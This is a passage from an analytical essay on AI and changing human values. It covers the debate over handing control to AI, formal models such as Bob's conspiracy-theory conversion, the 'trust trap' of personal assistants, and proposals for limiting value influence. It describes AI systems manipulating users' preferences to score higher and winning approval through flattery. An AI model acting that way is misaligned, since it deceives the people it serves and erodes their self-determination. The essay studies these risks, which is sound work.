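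Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. Castro's article for Newsweek quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He thought the report had confused an AI governing society with an AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

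Amodei's distinction between carrying out tasks and governing is real, but some decisions fall between the two. Carrying out one edit for an upload looks like a task. Deciding which edits a million uploads may have looks more like government, and an AI that carried out every request would in effect be applying a policy on which edits are allowed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

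Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the idea is common well beyond one company. In a Harvard lecture that he later published as an essay, he called it a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

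Some people defend a handover to AI as good. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that company leaders don't want a handover but thinks they have no worked-out alternative. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

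Both sides are mainly arguing about who decides, which is a separate question from what survives. The uploads controlled their AI through all forty edits but lost most of their compassion, so human control alone was not enough to preserve it. A wise AI with the power to refuse the uploads might have preserved it. But many people also value governing themselves, and a permanent handover would take that away from the first day, even if the AI preserved everything else they cared about.

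## When an AI can change the values it serves

The uploads thought of all forty edits themselves, and the AI only decided whether to help. But an AI with that much control over their lives would also affect what they asked for, so it could give them exactly what they wanted after helping to make them want it. It would choose what to show them when they were sad, how to describe the next edit, and whether to mention it at all.

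### The car and the weathervane

This creates a feedback loop. The AI learns what people want and acts on it, its actions change what they want, and it then learns and acts on the new wants. One writer on AI alignment has compared this to a self-driving car with a weathervane on its bonnet and instructions to drive wherever the vane points. The vane shows the wind's direction while the car is parked, but once the car moves, its own motion creates much of the airflow that turns the vane.

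Omohundro argues that agents guard their goals, but this would not stop an AI from changing what people want. If its goal is to give people what they want, persuading them to want something else leaves that goal unchanged. Similarly, someone who aims to wear the latest fashions can replace her wardrobe every spring without changing that aim. The AI may even have a reason to make people want simple things, because those wants are easier to satisfy.

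An AI can shift people's beliefs through conversation alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The experiment changed beliefs rather than values, and for the better, but an AI could use the same skill for other purposes.

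Religions, schools and advertisers have long tried to shape people's values, but human biology limited what they could do. A few sects did suppress sexual desire, and nearly died out as a result. Easy self-modification would remove these biological limits. Drugs like Ozempic already let people reduce their hunger. An AI that could design a similar drug for any drive, rewrite genes or adjust brain implants could go much further, and the genetic changes would not wear off.

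The loop might settle down, accelerate in one direction, swing back and forth or wander. Suppose a population's values move one step of fixed size in a random direction every year. Their typical distance from the start after n years is √n steps, which is 10 after a hundred years and 100 after ten thousand. If each step is half as long, they take four times as long to get equally far. But if the values also move 1 per cent of the way back to the start each year, their typical distance levels off at about 7 steps. Real changes wouldn't be random, since people would have reasons for them, but having a good reason for each step doesn't pull values back towards the start.

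### Whether there is an inherited core to lose

The worry assumes that human values now have a fairly stable inherited core, with cultural variation around it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, appear to deny this, saying that values come from cultural and social influences and are not innate. Yet they recommend starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that the same broad values, such as power, achievement and benevolence, are found all over the world. They grant that the theory may overstate how universal these values are.

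A common inheritance would explain such a pattern, but so would common circumstances, since every society has to raise children and settle quarrels. People who share a list of values may also rank them differently, as Ruth and a warlord might with power and benevolence.

Many inherited drives aren't values in the sense used here. Hardly anyone would miss thirst if a drug could remove it safely. Hunger influences what people value about meals, but the French and the Americans have rather different attitudes to food despite having much the same hunger. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that inheritance makes some values easy to acquire and others hard. This premise is enough for the argument, because editing could remove even these limits.

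The core also contains things that people might be glad to lose. Some psychologists think psychopathy, which may affect 2 to 4 per cent of people, is largely genetic. If they are right and infants could be treated safely, most people would probably want the treatment used. They might also want to remove people's readiness to see enemies as less than human, which makes wars easier to fight. But each change would alter the population that judges the next proposal, and the AI would then serve that new population.

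A superintelligent AI would probably see where this was heading, but it would have no reason to prevent it if its target was the wishes of whoever was alive at the time. Another proposed solution is for the AI to lock in people's fundamental values straight away and let only the means change. Hanson's difficulty applies here too, because people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental.

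### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* contains a minimal model of the loop. Bob has two possible sets of preferences, and at each step an AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

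The natural Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −100 to the first and 100 to the second. Each version of Bob can score any step, including steps that happen while he is the other version. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI plans three steps.

| Whose preferences score each step | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times | Better plan |
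|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Convert him |

Converting Bob loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the next two, judged by his current preferences. If the AI planned only two steps, it would leave him alone, because doing nothing would score 20 and converting him would score 0. If the AI used his final preferences instead, it would convert him even when planning a single step, because converting him would score 100 and doing nothing would score 10.

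Using his initial preferences gives the answer most people want, but only because he started with sensible ones. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way, and if he lost interest, it would convert him back.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is up and energetic, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob. No rule based only on the numbers can give both answers, so the AI would also need some test of which changes are legitimate.

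Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always preserve them either. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The other five fail in these ways:

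| What the AI aims for | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| What the person would have preferred at each step without the AI | It gives up on helping him to develop better preferences, and may still influence him |
| His current preferences, using only plans that leave their development as it would have been without the AI | It may allow little beyond doing nothing |
| His current preferences, looking one step ahead | It ignores later harm and makes the AI less useful |
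| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct, such as his idealised wishes | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may change him so that he no longer shares it |
| A plan that all his possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often the only such plan is to do nothing |

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. A video recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which attracts a click now and loses the viewer's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider one-way changes between two sets of preferences, with the AI judged by current preferences. They prove that if the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the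 change about.

Existing systems only roughly match these models. A recommender that earns reward for each click resembles an AI judged by current preferences. A chatbot trained to give answers that people rate highly after reading them is closer to an AI judged by final preferences, and flattery can earn a high rating.

### A population with personal assistants

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the loop to a whole population. In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant, and each person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions. Another point, the environment, represents the values that would work best under current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change.

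A person's values change through random exploration, her neighbours' values, what she learns from the environment, and her assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of the values she has held and pulls her values towards that average. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this usage isn't standard and that the quantity can be seen as a type of influence.

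For one person, without neighbours or exploration, the model reduces to two equations. V is her values, M is the assistant's record of them, E is the environment, and a dot means a rate of change:

V̇ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Ṁ = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast she learns from the environment, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record.

If the environment moves at a steady speed, she ends up a fixed (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it. With the simulations' usual values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no pull (α = 0), 40 if α is 0.1, and 120 if α is 0.5. Faster updating shortens the delay, to 24 steps when λ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a stronger pull always increases the total error, so the best pull is as close to zero as possible.

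The assistant's record is always 1/λ steps behind her (10 here), however strong the pull is. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as its record is close to their own values, so they get no warning when both have fallen far behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes it harder to escape because it also hides the gap between the person and the record.

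The simulations usually had 1,000 people and 60 dimensions, and added neighbours, exploration and sudden shocks. Recovery from a shock took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a smaller experiment with an extreme shock, people recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when α was 0.5 they were still far from the environment and using their assistants heavily when the run ended, about 120 steps after the shock.

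Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in. But the two equations imply that the gap left by a single shock would close slowly rather than become permanent. With the usual settings, about 6 per cent of the gap would remain after 120 steps at the weaker pull, and 37 per cent at the stronger one.

Lock-in deepens if institutions follow public opinion, because the environment then slows down as well. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from the environment, social change runs at half its outside speed when assistants have no pull, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

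Their remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull, and update its record faster, whenever someone's values no longer fit the environment. To do that, it would have to know what that person's values ought to be. The model also assumes that the environment always changes in the right direction. If uploads who cared less about strangers copied themselves faster, the model could count any remaining compassion as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that a strong attachment to past values might protect people when a society is eroding human rights. Their results therefore show how an AI could slow a change in values, but not whether doing so would be bad.

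### Preferences about changing

Bob's scores rate what the AI does, but they can't directly express a view about becoming a different Bob. People do have such views, and Kanwal and Tran try to build them into an AI's objective in their proposal for "constructive alignment". The AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five rules that they call meta-preferences. Two of these limit how far it may shift her preferences and how much she may regret the result, as described earlier. The other three require the AI to:

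- avoid creating conflict between her passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values;
- avoid increasing the factual errors that her preferences depend on;
- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran chose the rules called "meta-preferences", although the term suggests that the people affected did. They were guided by psychological research and accept that other choices are possible. Not everyone would agree with theirs. A woman entering a convent may want fewer options, and someone questioning the beliefs she grew up with may accept years of inner conflict for the sake of honesty. An AI could ask each person how she wants to change, but her answer would be another preference that the AI could influence.

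The rule about inner conflict also allows an AI to resolve a conflict by removing a commitment. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support a family but whose long hours undermine that commitment. Kanwal and Tran would want the AI to help bring the work back into line with it. But their formula measures only how much the layers of preference disagree, and the disagreement would also disappear if the person stopped caring about the family. The rule about facts wouldn't prevent this, since an edit can remove an attachment without creating a false belief. The limit on influence might, but it depends on a baseline for how the person would have developed otherwise.

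### Whether an AI could leave people's values alone

Kanwal and Tran reject neutrality as a way for an AI to avoid this problem, because any system that people interact with makes some choices easier than others. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. An AI explaining a treatment could give both figures, but it would still have to put one of them first.

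Designers could try for a more modest neutrality by building an AI that never chooses an action because of its effect on someone's values. Such an AI wouldn't convert Bob to raise its score. It would still have side effects, just as chess programs changed how people play and think about chess although nobody built them to do that. Small effects can also add up if every assistant has the same ones. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues found that when assistants pull everyone towards one developer's principles, subcultures become less distinct, even if neighbours have little influence on one another.

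Several of these proposals compare what people want with what they would have wanted without the AI. Researchers can estimate the effect of removing a technology if the question is small enough. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which some Facebook users gave up the site before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being than those who stayed. But they still lived in a country full of Facebook users, so the experiment doesn't show what Americans would have wanted if nobody had invented Facebook.

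When an AI runs much of a civilisation, "without the AI" is ambiguous. It could mean a world that never invented such an AI, one that banned it, one that switches it off tomorrow, or one in which it exists but does as little as possible. People would probably want different things in each. A world that had banned AI, for instance, would presumably be more cautious than ours.

Even after someone picks one of these worlds, small differences can grow. A difference between two histories that doubled every year would be about a million times larger after twenty years. At best, someone could calculate a range of values that people might have come to hold, with rough probabilities. For distant times, that range may be too wide to guide an AI.

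Using people's recorded values from just before the AI arrived would avoid the guesswork. There would be plenty of evidence about those values, but they would offer little guidance on uploads or edited motives, because hardly anyone would have had to think about either.

### Which criteria the loop damages

Approval afterwards is the least safe standard, because an AI that serves it can produce the approval that is supposed to justify its actions, as Bob's AI does in a single step. Approval beforehand is only a little safer. It provides some justification when people form their own wishes, but an AI could get it every time by talking the uploads into each request. Descent and psychological continuity give the AI no reason to manipulate people, but they also give it little reason not to, since it could change people completely as long as it did so gradually.

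Suppose an AI serves the values people would have if they were idealised, for example by knowing more. This resists manipulation only if the AI starts from people as they were on a fixed date, since otherwise it can change people first and idealise them afterwards. Even with a fixed date, Yudkowsky's version depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the AI must predict how they would influence each other over years. That is about as hard as predicting a world without the AI.

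Of the criteria, only exact sameness, approval from the start and extrapolation from the first generation compare later people with a standard that the AI can't change by changing those people. Under these three, the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please. But it could still change them as a side effect of serving their old wishes, as it did with Derek. Assistants could also influence people before anyone records the starting values, and those now in use may already be doing so.

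A fixed standard preserves the first generation's mistakes unless it includes some way to correct them. A compromise is to let values change but pull them back towards the start, like the 1 per cent pull on the wandering population. Someone would have to choose the strength of that pull without being able to run a civilisation several times to find the best setting. The same pull that drew Ruth back to the ward would also draw her back to bluntness. The pull could instead be towards inherited human dispositions, which would leave culture freer to change, but those dispositions include a readiness to see enemies as less than human.
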